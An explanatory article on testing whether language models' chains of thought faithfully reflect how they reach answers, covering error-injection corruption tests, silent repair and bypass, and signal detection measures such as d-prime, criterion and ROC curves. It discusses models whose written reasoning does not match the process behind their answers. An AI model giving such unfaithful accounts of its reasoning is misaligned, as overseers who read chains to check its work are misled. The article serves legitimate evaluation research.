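# Separating error sensitivity from answer bias in tests of reasoning faithfulness

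## What a corrupted-reasoning test can and cannot show

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Some models write one when the user asks them to think step by step, and newer reasoning models are trained to do it without being asked. Writing out the steps often improves results on mathematics and other multi-step problems, and it produces a text that people can read. Researchers in medicine, law and AI safety have treated this text (the "chain") as an account of how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to help sort 1,000 papers on the technique, and estimated that 21.7% of them base a method or a safety argument on that assumption. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

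The assumption holds only if the chain is faithful, meaning that the written reasoning represents the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and Barez and colleagues split it into four requirements: each step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the reasoning, the chain should disclose every critical factor, and the steps should meet ordinary standards of sound argument. They hold the last one more loosely, since a model can reason badly and report it truthfully. Checking any of this against the model's internal computation is slow and has so far covered only small case studies, so most tests rely on behaviour, which limits what they can establish. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) treats consistent behaviour as necessary for faithfulness but not enough to prove it.

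A corruption test puts an error into a model's chain of thought and records how the model responds. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early version at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, calls corruption studies the standard tool for evaluating faithfulness. These studies assume that if the answer comes from the chain, corrupting the chain should change the answer. They also rely on a weaker inference, that an unchanged answer must have come from somewhere else.

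### One problem, one wrong step

In a made-up example, a baker bakes 4 trays of 6 rolls, sells 9 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does the baker fill? An intact chain of reasoning is 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15 and 15 ÷ 3 = 5, so the answer is 5.

Now a researcher replaces the first step with "4 × 6 = 27", deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. The model could do so in several ways.

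| What the model writes after "4 × 6 = 27" | Final answer |
|---|---|
| 27 − 9 = 18. 18 ÷ 3 = 6. | 6 |
| Wait, 4 × 6 is 24. 24 − 9 = 15. 15 ÷ 3 = 5. | 5 |
| 24 − 9 = 15. 15 ÷ 3 = 5. | 5 |
| 27 − 9 = 18. 18 ÷ 3 = 6. The baker fills 5 bags. | 5 |
| 27 ÷ 3 = 9. | 9 |

Three of the five continuations end in recovery, meaning they reach the correct answer despite an error injected into the chain. The term "recovery" refers only to this outcome, whatever its cause.

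The planted error also has to be one that would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it forward. If the researcher had changed the rolls to buns, an answer of 5 would show nothing. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, checked by hand that each number they altered met this requirement. Without such a check, some correct answers that follow harmless edits would be counted as recoveries.

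Designs differ in how much opportunity they give the model to solve the problem again after the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cut the chain at the wrong step and force the model to continue, as in the example. They avoid showing the whole corrupted chain and asking for the answer in a new turn, because the model could then solve the problem afresh from the question. Forcing a continuation makes this harder, but the model can still go back to the question.

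### Why the answer can stay the same

One cause is that the model detected the error and repaired it. Sometimes it states the correction, as in the second row of the table, and sometimes it just uses the right number in the next step. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model computes a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, when it should be 13, and later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without comment. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted "3+4=6" in a word problem. The chain concluded $20, but the model gave the correct answer, $18. They list memorised answers and re-solving from the question as alternative explanations to silent detection.

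Those rivals belong to the second cause, in which the model did not use the chain. It may have remembered the answer or computed 4 × 6 directly from the question. Models also reach right answers after errors nobody planted. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that grades reasoning over a supplied text step by step, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. The worked cases include one model that fell back on memorised knowledge and another that partly caught its mistake and adjusted, a difference that can't be seen from the final answers alone.

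The third cause is the default answer, which the model gives from the question alone. In this case the model uses the chain, but not enough to change its answer. Suppose the model gives 5 a probability of 90% from the question alone, and after the corrupted chain it gives 5 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%. A researcher who records only the most likely answer sees 5 both times and concludes that the chain had no effect, although it lowered the probability of 5 by 30 percentage points. If the model had ignored the chain, that probability would have stayed at 90%.

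A model with a strong default answer may still be influenced by its chain of thought. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested two interventions on five small models and four yes-or-no tasks. When they replaced the chain with an ellipsis, the answer flipped at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, so the models mostly did not need the chain. When they substituted a misleading chain, flips became more common, and on a task about spotting anachronisms they exceeded 50% for every model. A low flip rate when the chain is removed therefore does not predict a low flip rate when it is corrupted.

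Given these causes, the results of *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) seem less decisive than its title implies. The paper covers 14 models on four medical benchmarks. Corrupting the reasoning chain produced a median accuracy change of roughly zero, and asking for a chain gave no better accuracy than asking for the answer directly. The second finding suggests that the models have strong default answers. But the first is compatible with all three causes, and it concerns accuracy, which can stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

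A reader of the continuation can only partly sort out the causes. Jia and Mu distinguish silent bypass, where the model ignores the error and continues with the correct reasoning, from self-correction, where it points the error out, and error propagation, where it follows the error to a wrong answer. For Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the shares were 94.5%, 1.6% and 3.9%, respectively. They attribute the large share of silent bypass to arithmetic shortcuts that don't use the corrupted chain. That may well be right, but the text would look the same if the model had detected the wrong number and replaced it without saying so.

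The split between bypass and self-correction also depended on the instructions given to the language model that classified the continuations. Across all the datasets, 15,336 continuations had not followed the error, and four versions of the instructions put the bypass share of these between 4.0% and 89.2%. Human annotators were much more consistent, agreeing with each other on 97.4% of a sample of 500. However, they were judging whether the text contains a correction, and when it contains none, it remains unclear why the model did not follow the error.

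### Why the answer can change

A changed answer is easier to interpret, and often means that the model followed the error. In the bakery problem, an answer of 6 is good evidence of this because it is what the wrong step implies. An answer of 9 is much weaker evidence. The model left out the rolls already sold, which it could also have done after an uncorrupted first step.

Language models usually choose their answers at random from likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four models attempt each of several hundred mathematics problems eight times. Qwen2.5-7B got between 15% and 85% of its attempts right on 177 of 550 problems, as did Llama-3.1-8B on 184 of 550, Mistral-7B on 177 of 400, and the stronger Phi-4 on 25 of 400. For the three weaker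 models, the answers to between 32% and 44% of the problems changed from run to run even though nobody had altered the reasoning.

Many corruption tests start only from chains that led to a correct answer, and some of those answers would change on a rerun even without a planted error. Suppose a model solves a problem on 70% of its runs, and the researcher keeps only the correct ones. Rerunning the model from the beginning, with no error planted, would change the answer 30% of the time. If the answer changed 35% of the time after an error was planted, the researcher could attribute only about five percentage points to the error. The 30% baseline is the high end, since an intact opening step would make the answer somewhat more stable. Chance can also hide an effect, because a model reduced to guessing on a two-option question keeps its original answer half the time.

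To separate error sensitivity from answer bias, a test needs a clean control, such as the same trial with an intact chain or with a harmless edit in place of the error. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) uses a simple control, comparing performance after an injected bad thought with performance without the injection.

### Answers, corrections and verdicts

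Studies in this field record three different responses, which are easy to confuse because papers use terms like "error detection" or "self-correction" for all three.

The final answer is the easiest to collect and score. An unprompted correction is a remark in the model's continuation that something is wrong, such as the "Wait" in the table. A verdict is the model's response when someone asks it directly whether a chain contains an error.

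Models can fail to correct errors that they are able to recognize, so a missing correction does not show that a model was unable to find the error. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that took a plainly illogical step on a hard mathematics problem and never acknowledged it in their reasoning, yet classified the same step as illogical when asked about it in a separate run. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own output. Across 14 open models, the rate of right answers was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own output. A fall from 80% to 28%, for example, would be a relative loss of 65%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this loss.

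Finding an error and fixing it are separate too. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to recognise and correct planted errors. When the models caught a mistake of their own, they often repeated it anyway. Theron found something like the reverse, that models could repair errors their stated confidence had not reflected. The models stated their confidence after every step, and at the first real error it fell by ten points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama and in 1.6% or fewer for the other three. But when Theron replaced the stated confidence at that step with 10%, the models reached the right answer more often than with 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model.

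### Reliance is not error sensitivity

The usual corruption score, the share of answers that change when the chain is corrupted, is meant to measure reliance, which is how far the content of the chain moves the final answer. But the score depends heavily on error sensitivity, which is how well the model tells corrupted chains from intact ones.

Two models could both answer 5 on a hundred corrupted copies of the bakery problem for different reasons. The first reads every step, finds the 27 each time and replaces it with 24. The second ignores the chain and answers from the question alone. Both score zero for reliance, but that score badly understates how much the first model relies on the chain. On a harder problem, a sound chain containing a step it could not have worked out alone would change its answer.

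A corrupted-reasoning test can give the same score to a model that rarely uses its reasoning chain and to one that usually uses it but repairs the planted error. Let *r* be the chance that a model bases its answer on the chain, and *s* the chance that, when it does, it catches and repairs the error. Ignoring default answers and random variation, the answer changes with probability *r* × (1 − *s*). A model with *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.9 changes 9% of its answers, and so does a model with *r* = 0.09 and *s* = 0, although the first uses its chain ten times as often.

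Researchers disagree about how to score a model that finds a mistake in its reasoning and gives the answer it knows to be correct. Cox and colleagues count this as unfaithful, though they grant that it may be the preferable behaviour. Yee and colleagues object that the model may announce the error and fully repair it, and that recovering in this way is not evidence of unfaithfulness. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) use a score consistent with that view in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. A model passes if it either explicitly corrects the inserted step and keeps its conclusion, or follows the step and changes its conclusion to match.

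This seems the better rule for open repairs, because the chain, including the correction, then leads to the answer. It does not settle how to treat silent repairs. A model that reads "27", notices the mistake and says nothing has used its chain closely and has good error sensitivity. But its written chain supports 6 bags when the answer is 5, so the chain fails as an explanation. The same text could also come from a model that never looked at the chain, or from one whose default answer was too strong to shift. A researcher would have to measure something other than the text to tell these causes apart.

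## How d-prime, the criterion and ROC curves separate two kinds of performance

Signal detection theory is easiest to apply to verdicts, where a researcher shows a model a mixture of corrupted and intact chains and asks whether each contains an error. How often the model answers yes depends both on how well it can tell the two kinds of chain apart and on how much evidence it needs before it reports an error. Signal detection theory estimates these two factors separately.

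Psychologists developed the method to study perception and memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) traces it to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that people misjudge which of two weights is heavier because their sensations vary randomly from one lift to the next. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets extended the idea to tasks in which people judge one item at a time and answer yes or no. David Green and Swets set out the theory at length in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), and Neil Macmillan and Douglas Creelman's *Detection Theory: A User's Guide* (1991) became a standard handbook.

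Signal detection theory has been applied to quality-control inspection, a task close to error checking. Inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) attributes this decline mostly to inspectors becoming less willing to call an item faulty, rather than less able to see faults. The distinction matters because making inspectors more willing to report faults would not improve their ability to see them.

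### Four outcomes and three checkers

Each verdict has one of four outcomes.

| | The model reports an error | The model reports no error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted chain | Hit | Miss |
| Intact chain | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of corrupted chains in which the model reports an error. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of intact chains in which it reports one. These two rates determine the others in the table, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA. In medicine and machine learning, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate alone, but calculating error sensitivity requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

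Suppose three checkers each judge 100 corrupted and 100 intact chains. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate. The last two columns show d-prime (d′), which measures error sensitivity, and the criterion (c), which measures how much evidence the checker needs to report an error.

| Checker | H | FA | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
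| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.28 |

A study that used only corrupted chains would score A and C at 90% and B much lower. But C also reports an error in 90% of the intact chains, so its verdicts don't help distinguish corrupted chains from intact ones. OECS calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake in research on people.

Balanced accuracy exposes C but does not distinguish A from B. Checker A misses 10 errors and raises 40 false alarms, while B misses 40 and raises 10. They are equally good at telling chains with errors from chains without them, and differ only in how readily they report an error.

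### From two rates to two distances

The theory assumes that each chain gives the checker some amount of evidence of an error, expressed as a single number. Corrupted chains give more evidence on average than correct ones, but the amounts overlap because a correct but unusual step can look wrong and a subtle error can look fine. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from each kind of chain follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the two distributions have the same standard deviation. The checker reports an error whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff.

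The hit rate is the share of the corrupted-chain curve above the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the intact-chain curve above it. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates. Only moving the curves apart, or making them narrower, can raise the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate.

The function z turns these shares into distances. If a share *p* of a bell curve lies above the cutoff, the centre of the curve is z(*p*) standard deviations above the cutoff. When half of the curve lies above the cutoff, the centre is at the cutoff, so z(0.50) = 0. When 90% lies above it, the centre is 1.28 standard deviations above the cutoff, so z(0.90) = 1.28. A share under one half gives a negative number because the centre is below the cutoff. Spreadsheets have a built-in function for z, such as NORM.S.INV in Excel.

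The centre of the corrupted-chain curve is therefore z(H) above the cutoff, and the centre of the intact-chain curve is z(FA) above it. Subtracting one from the other gives the distance between the centres:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the point midway between the two centres. That midpoint is the average of z(H) and z(FA) above the cutoff, so the cutoff is the same distance below the midpoint:

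c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

For checker A, z(H) is 1.28 and z(FA) is −0.25. The centres are therefore 1.53 standard deviations apart (d′ = 1.53), and the cutoff is 0.51 below their midpoint (c = −0.51). A negative c means the checker reports errors readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to. For checker B, z(H) is 0.25 and z(FA) is −1.28, which gives the same d′ but a c of +0.51. For checker C, both centres are 1.28 above the cutoff, so the two curves coincide and d′ is 0.

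The sign of c often causes confusion. Some authors, as Stanislaw and Todorov note, leave the minus sign out of the formula, so their negative values mean reluctance to answer yes. The formula and tables in OECS also omit it, although the accompanying text gives a negative c to someone who answers yes readily. Recalculating c from the hit and false-alarm rates makes published values comparable.

Checkers A and B tie on balanced accuracy only because their cutoffs are equally far from the midpoint. If A reported errors as readily as C (c = −1.28), its hit rate would rise to 0.98 and its false-alarm rate to 0.70. Its balanced accuracy would fall from 75% to 64%, even though its error sensitivity would not change. OECS has a similar example with two people taking a memory test. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and the other has rates of 0.98 and 0.50. Their average accuracies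 are 84% and 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both.

### What should move the criterion

A nonzero criterion isn't necessarily a fault. The best position for the cutoff depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the optimal criterion as

c = ln β / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. In error checking, β is the ratio of intact to corrupted chains, multiplied by the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a miss. (Each cost is the difference in value between the right and the wrong verdict on that kind of chain.) If the two kinds of chain are equally common and the two mistakes equally costly, β is 1 and the best criterion is 0.

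If only one chain in ten contains an error, and misses and false alarms are still equally bad, then β is 9 and a checker with a d′ of 1.53 should adopt a criterion of +1.43. It would catch only 25% of the errors and raise false alarms on 1.4% of the intact chains. This checker would be making as few mistakes as its evidence allows, but a researcher looking at the hit rate might conclude that it can't detect errors. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, that would exactly offset the rarity of errors, and the best criterion would return to 0.

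People shift their criterion in the expected direction. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* covers two experiments, with 43 and 39 participants, on detecting faint tactile stimuli. The criterion was on average 0.21 lower when the researchers told participants that a stimulus was likely than when they told them it was unlikely. This happened whether participants received the information once per block of 12 trials or before every trial.

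Base rates and payoffs should not change d′, because they add no evidence to the chain. A researcher can check this by telling a model that errors are rare, then that they are common, while showing it the same chains. If c changes and d′ does not, the result fits the theory. A change in d′ would be harder to interpret. A higher penalty for misses might improve the model's error sensitivity by making it recheck each step, but if the two curves have unequal widths, d′ can change even if sensitivity has not.

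The formulas also assume that the cutoff stays fixed during the test. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025) cites mounting evidence that observers keep adjusting it to the demands of the task. These shifts lower the estimate of d′. If a model behaved like checker A on half of the trials and like B on the other half, its combined hit rate would be 0.75 and its false-alarm rate 0.25, giving a d′ of 1.35 even though its d′ was 1.53 in each half. Pooling verdicts from several prompts or models before calculating d′ has the same effect.

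### Tracing the curve

Checkers A and B could be a single model under two sets of instructions, told in one to mention any doubt and in the other to report an error only when sure. Instructions in between might give a hit rate of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.22, which correspond to a d′ of 1.53 and a criterion of 0. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The points for A, B and the instructions in between all lie on the same curve. Checker C lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal and the verdicts are no better than chance.

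Changing the instructions yields one point on the ROC curve per run, while confidence ratings yield several. The researcher asks for a rating from 1 (sure there is no error) to 6 (sure there is one) and then applies different cutoffs to the same ratings. Counting only a 6 as a report of an error gives the strictest point, counting 5 and 6 gives the next, and so on, for a total of five points.

Stanislaw and Todorov work through hypothetical ratings of 50 trials with a signal and 25 without. Their data are shown below, with the signal trials relabeled as corrupted chains and the others as intact chains.

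| Ratings that count as reporting an error | H | FA | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 0.99 (50 of 50) | 0.68 (17 of 25) | 1.86 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.92 (46 of 50) | 0.44 (11 of 25) | 1.56 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.76 (38 of 50) | 0.40 (10 of 25) | 0.96 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.60 (30 of 50) | 0.28 (7 of 25) | 0.84 |
| 6 only | 0.36 (18 of 50) | 0.02 (0 of 25) | 1.70 |

They adjusted the two extreme rates, replacing 1 with 0.99 and 0 with 0.02, because z is infinite at both.

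The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises all the points on the curve. It is 0.5 for a checker at chance and 1 for a perfect one. If someone picks one corrupted and one intact chain at random, the AUC is the probability that the corrupted one gives more evidence of an error. When the two bell curves have equal widths, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a distance back into a share. Checkers A and B both have an AUC of 0.86.

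For the ratings in the table, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.80. Stanislaw and Todorov fitted a smooth curve based on normal distributions and got 0.82. Straight lines generally underestimate the area because they cut off the bulges between the points, and the loss grows when there are few ratings. (Some rival theories predict that the true curve is itself straight.)

The AUC does not depend on the criterion, which makes it useful for measuring error sensitivity but less useful for predicting behaviour. A model with an AUC of 0.86 might have a criterion so strict that it never reports an error. The AUC also does not reflect how common errors are. If one chain in 100 is corrupted, only about 6% of checker B's error reports will be correct.

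The AUC also doesn't capture the shape of the curve. Suppose two checkers both have an AUC of 0.86, but for one of them the evidence from corrupted chains is twice as widely spread as the evidence from intact chains. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this checker catches 65% of the errors, while the one with equal spreads catches 46%. At a false-alarm rate of 40%, the checker with unequal spreads catches 86% and the other catches 90%. Someone who can tolerate few false alarms would have good reason to prefer the checker with unequal spreads.

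### When the two curves have different widths

Assuming equal widths is convenient, but the assumption may not hold for corrupted chains. Planted errors range from glaring to barely visible, which could spread out the evidence from corrupted chains much more than the evidence from intact ones. Testing whether language models meet the assumption requires more than a single pair of rates.

Ratings can be used to test whether the evidence from intact and corrupted chains is equally spread out. The test uses the z-ROC, a plot of z(H) against z(FA). If both distributions are normal, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for intact chains divided by the standard deviation for corrupted chains. A slope of 1 therefore means the standard deviations are equal. If evidence from corrupted chains is more spread out, the slope is below 1, because a given movement of the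 cutoff changes z(H) less than z(FA).

The slope in the example from Stanislaw and Todorov is 1.28, so the evidence from intact chains varies more than the evidence from chains with errors. They attribute the wide range of d′ values in the table to this difference, but it can explain only part of the range. The fitted line implies that d′ should decline steadily from 1.65 at the most lenient cutoff to 0.95 at the strictest, whereas in the table it falls to 0.84 and then jumps to 1.70. The jump comes from a cutoff with no false alarms in 25 trials, where d′ depends on the adjustment made to the zero rate. With so few trials, the effects of sampling error and unequal variance are hard to distinguish.

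The estimated slope also depends on the fitting method. Ordinary regression of z(H) on z(FA) gives a slope of 0.99 for these data, which would suggest that the two distributions have equal widths. But ordinary regression assumes that only one variable contains sampling error, and here both do, so Stanislaw and Todorov recommend software designed for rating data.

When the slope, *s*, differs from 1, researchers can replace d′ with d_a. This is also a distance between the two centres, but its unit is the root mean square of the two standard deviations (square both, average them and take the square root). From any point on the fitted line,

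d_a = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × (z(H) − *s* × z(FA))

For the ratings above, d_a is 1.32 at every cutoff. When *s* is 1, the formula reduces to d′. Dividing d_a by √2 and applying Φ gives the AUC, as with d′.

Ignoring the widths can even reverse a ranking. In *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) imagine that Tim and John each see 1,000 objects and later try to pick them out from 1,000 new ones. Tim correctly recognises 900 old objects and wrongly identifies 500 new ones as old, while John's figures are 800 and 150. John has the higher d′, 1.88 against 1.28. But Brady and colleagues constructed the example so that, if Tim were stricter about calling an object old, he would have 850 hits and 100 false alarms, better than John on both counts, with a d′ of 2.32.

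This case is extreme because, if the distributions are normal, Tim's two points give a z-ROC slope of about 0.2, meaning that his evidence for old objects is roughly five times as spread out as his evidence for new ones. But a smaller difference in spread can also reverse a close ranking, and someone with only the first pair of rates could not detect it. A′, an alternative measure that many researchers have used to avoid assumptions about the distributions, also gives John the higher score. Brady and colleagues argue that A′ makes its own assumptions, which are largely untenable when stated explicitly.

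### Choosing between two chains

A forced-choice test avoids most of the trouble with cutoffs. The researcher shows the model two chains, one corrupted and one intact, and asks which contains the error. The model only has to pick the chain with stronger evidence of an error, so a general readiness to report errors gives it no advantage. Under the theory, the share of correct choices equals the AUC, so Checkers A and B would both score 86% and Checker C would score 50%. Brady and colleagues recommend forced choice as the default for memory researchers who only need to know which condition or group performs better, and full ROC curves for studies that have to use yes-or-no questions.

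Forced choice does not remove every bias, since a model may favour whichever chain comes first. Suppose a checker with a d′ of 1.53 chooses the first chain in 98% of the trials where the error is there and in 47% of the trials where the error is in the second. If the error comes first in half of the trials, 76% of its choices are right, compared with 86% without the bias. The researcher can correct for this by counting a choice of the first chain as a hit when the error is there and as a false alarm when the error is in the second. The hit rate is then 0.98 and the false-alarm rate 0.47, and dividing z(H) − z(FA) by √2 gives a d′ of about 1.5. The researcher divides by √2 because each choice involves random variation from two chains.

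When both chains solve the same problem and differ in a single line, the model can find the altered step by comparing the texts and then judge only that step. This is easier than checking one chain from beginning to end, so the score may be higher than the AUC from single verdicts. Pairing chains from different problems prevents this comparison but mixes easy problems with hard ones.

### Rates of 0 and 1

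A checker that reports an error in every corrupted chain has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A false-alarm rate of 0 causes the same problem. In either case, d′ has no usable value unless the researcher adjusts the counts. Perfect rates are likely when the planted errors are obvious or there are few trials.

The log-linear correction adds 0.5 each to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the counts of corrupted and intact chains. Its advocates apply it to all the data, not just to extreme rates. If a model reports an error in 50 of 50 corrupted chains and 5 of 50 intact ones, the corrected rates are 50.5/51 and 5.5/51, and d′ is 3.57. If it reports an error in 500 of 500 and 50 of 500, the observed rates are the same, but d′ is 4.37. A higher estimate is reasonable because the larger test rules out some lower hit rates that the smaller one doesn't, but the exact figure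 depends on the 0.5 added to the counts.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the log-linear correction with a common alternative that changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. Hautus simulated tests with known values of d′, repeating each combination of settings 10,000 times. The log-linear correction was usually closer to the true value and always underestimated it, while the alternative could overestimate or underestimate it. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0.95 and 100 trials, the alternative's average estimate was only 0.56, and with 400 trials it was about 0.95. The errors were largest for observers who were very ready or very reluctant to respond, so a change in criterion alone could look like a change in error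 sensitivity.

Researchers have not settled on which correction to use. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, call the available corrections arbitrary and ask how well each recovers true performance. *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task* compares generalised versions of the usual corrections and favours two, a "1/N" rule and an adaptive form of the log-linear rule. If a conclusion changes with the correction, there is not enough data to support it.

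When a model never reports an error, the correction can produce a positive d′ even though the model has not distinguished corrupted chains from intact ones. With 50 corrupted and 50 intact chains, both corrected rates are 0.5/51 and d′ is correctly 0. With 50 corrupted and 200 intact chains, the corrected hit rate is still 0.5/51 but the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5/201, so d′ is 0.47. Using equal numbers of corrupted and intact chains prevents this.

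Ratings reduce the need for corrections, because a researcher can merge neighbouring categories until no rate is 0 or 1. OECS attributes most extreme rates to the experiment, which may be too easy, be too short or push people towards one response. In a corruption test, researchers can address this by planting subtler errors and using more chains, so that even a strong model misses some errors and raises a few false alarms.

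## The case for reading answer changes as reliance on the reasoning

Most corruption tests collect no verdict and score reliance by the share of answers that change. The argument for this is causal. If the content of a chain helps produce the answer, changing that content in the right way should change the answer. An answer that stays the same however the chain is changed cannot depend on it.

### Intervening on a chain

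"The right way" has a fairly precise meaning in the philosophy of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a surgical change to a supposed cause. It must override whatever normally sets the cause, and it may affect the outcome only through that cause. A drug trial can fail the second condition if taking any pill has a placebo effect, because patients given the drug can recover even though the drug itself does nothing.

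Chains of thought are unusually well suited to this kind of experiment. Good chains and right answers tend to occur together, but a model that can answer correctly without the chain could also produce both. Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the chain by overwriting part of it while keeping the question, the earlier steps and the model the same. An edit might still change the answer by making the text look odd rather than by making it wrong, so a harmless edit serves as a control.

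Edits can show that a model relies on its reasoning more easily than they can show that it doesn't. One edit that reliably changes the answer is enough to show that the answer depends on the chain of thought. Ruling out any dependence would require testing every possible edit, and a study tests only a few.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) states the argument as a theorem. Basu and Chakraborty delete one sentence of a chain at a time and check whether the answer changes. The share of deletions that change the answer equals the average size of the sentences' causal effects if the same text always yields the same answer and the model treats the shortened chain as genuine. Researchers can roughly meet the first condition by turning off random sampling. Basu and Chakraborty call the second the key limitation, because a model that recognises the gap and compensates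 for it would bias the estimate.

Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on 16 recent models. On GSM8K, deleting a sentence changed the answer 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 8.8% of the time for GPT-5.4. On a task of classifying reviews as positive or negative, GPT-5.4's figure was 0.1%. A chain could score that low because it contains the same information more than once. If a chain for the bakery problem contains both "4 × 6 = 24" and "so there are 24 rolls", either sentence can be deleted without changing the answer, even if the model takes the 24 entirely from the chain. Basu and Chakraborty think repetition can't explain the low score. They reason that with *k* separate routes to the answer, at most 1/*k* of deletions can matter, so 0.1% would imply an absurd 1,000 routes. But two routes are enough to keep the answer the same whichever single sentence is deleted.

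One of their own results supports the same point. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the GSM8K problems with a chain and 2% without one, yet deleting a single sentence from the chain changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The 2% probably understates what the model can do without a chain, because it scored only 3% without one on the two-way review task, where guessing would give about 50%. That suggests it often gave no usable answer. Still, an answer can depend on a chain as a whole while depending on hardly any of its individual sentences.

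### The Anthropic experiments

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model, which Anthropic had trained as a chat assistant, on eight multiple-choice tasks. These included grade-school science (ARC), algebra word problems (AQuA) and logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam (LogiQA). For each question they sampled 100 chains of reasoning, which averaged four sentences.

In the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model for its answer straight away. In the added-mistakes test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include an error. They then deleted everything after that sentence and had the original model write the rest before answering.

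In one example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a made-up people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of all Huhulians have at least four. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The researchers note that the model often picks the nearest option in such cases, but here 7.2% is slightly nearer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the error completely.

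Each task's score is the area over a curve that plots how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or mistake. The score is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it always does.

| Task | Score, truncation | Score, added mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
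| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the causal reading, the chain largely determines the answer on AQuA and hardly affects it on ARC Easy. The scores can also reveal a chain's influence on answers when it barely improves accuracy or even lowers it. Writing a chain improved accuracy on LogiQA by about one percentage point and lowered it on HellaSwag, yet mistakes in the chain changed the answers on both tasks fairly often.

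Lanham and colleagues claimed less for these numbers than later citations might suggest. They designed each test to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and did not regard any of them as conclusive evidence that a chain is faithful. They also had no independent way to observe the model's internal reasoning. When they inspected the edits, they found that the second model had produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may have contained no error or an absurd one. If answers changed after half of the plausible mistakes and never after the failed edits, a 20% failure rate would lower the measured rate of answer changes from 50% to 40%.

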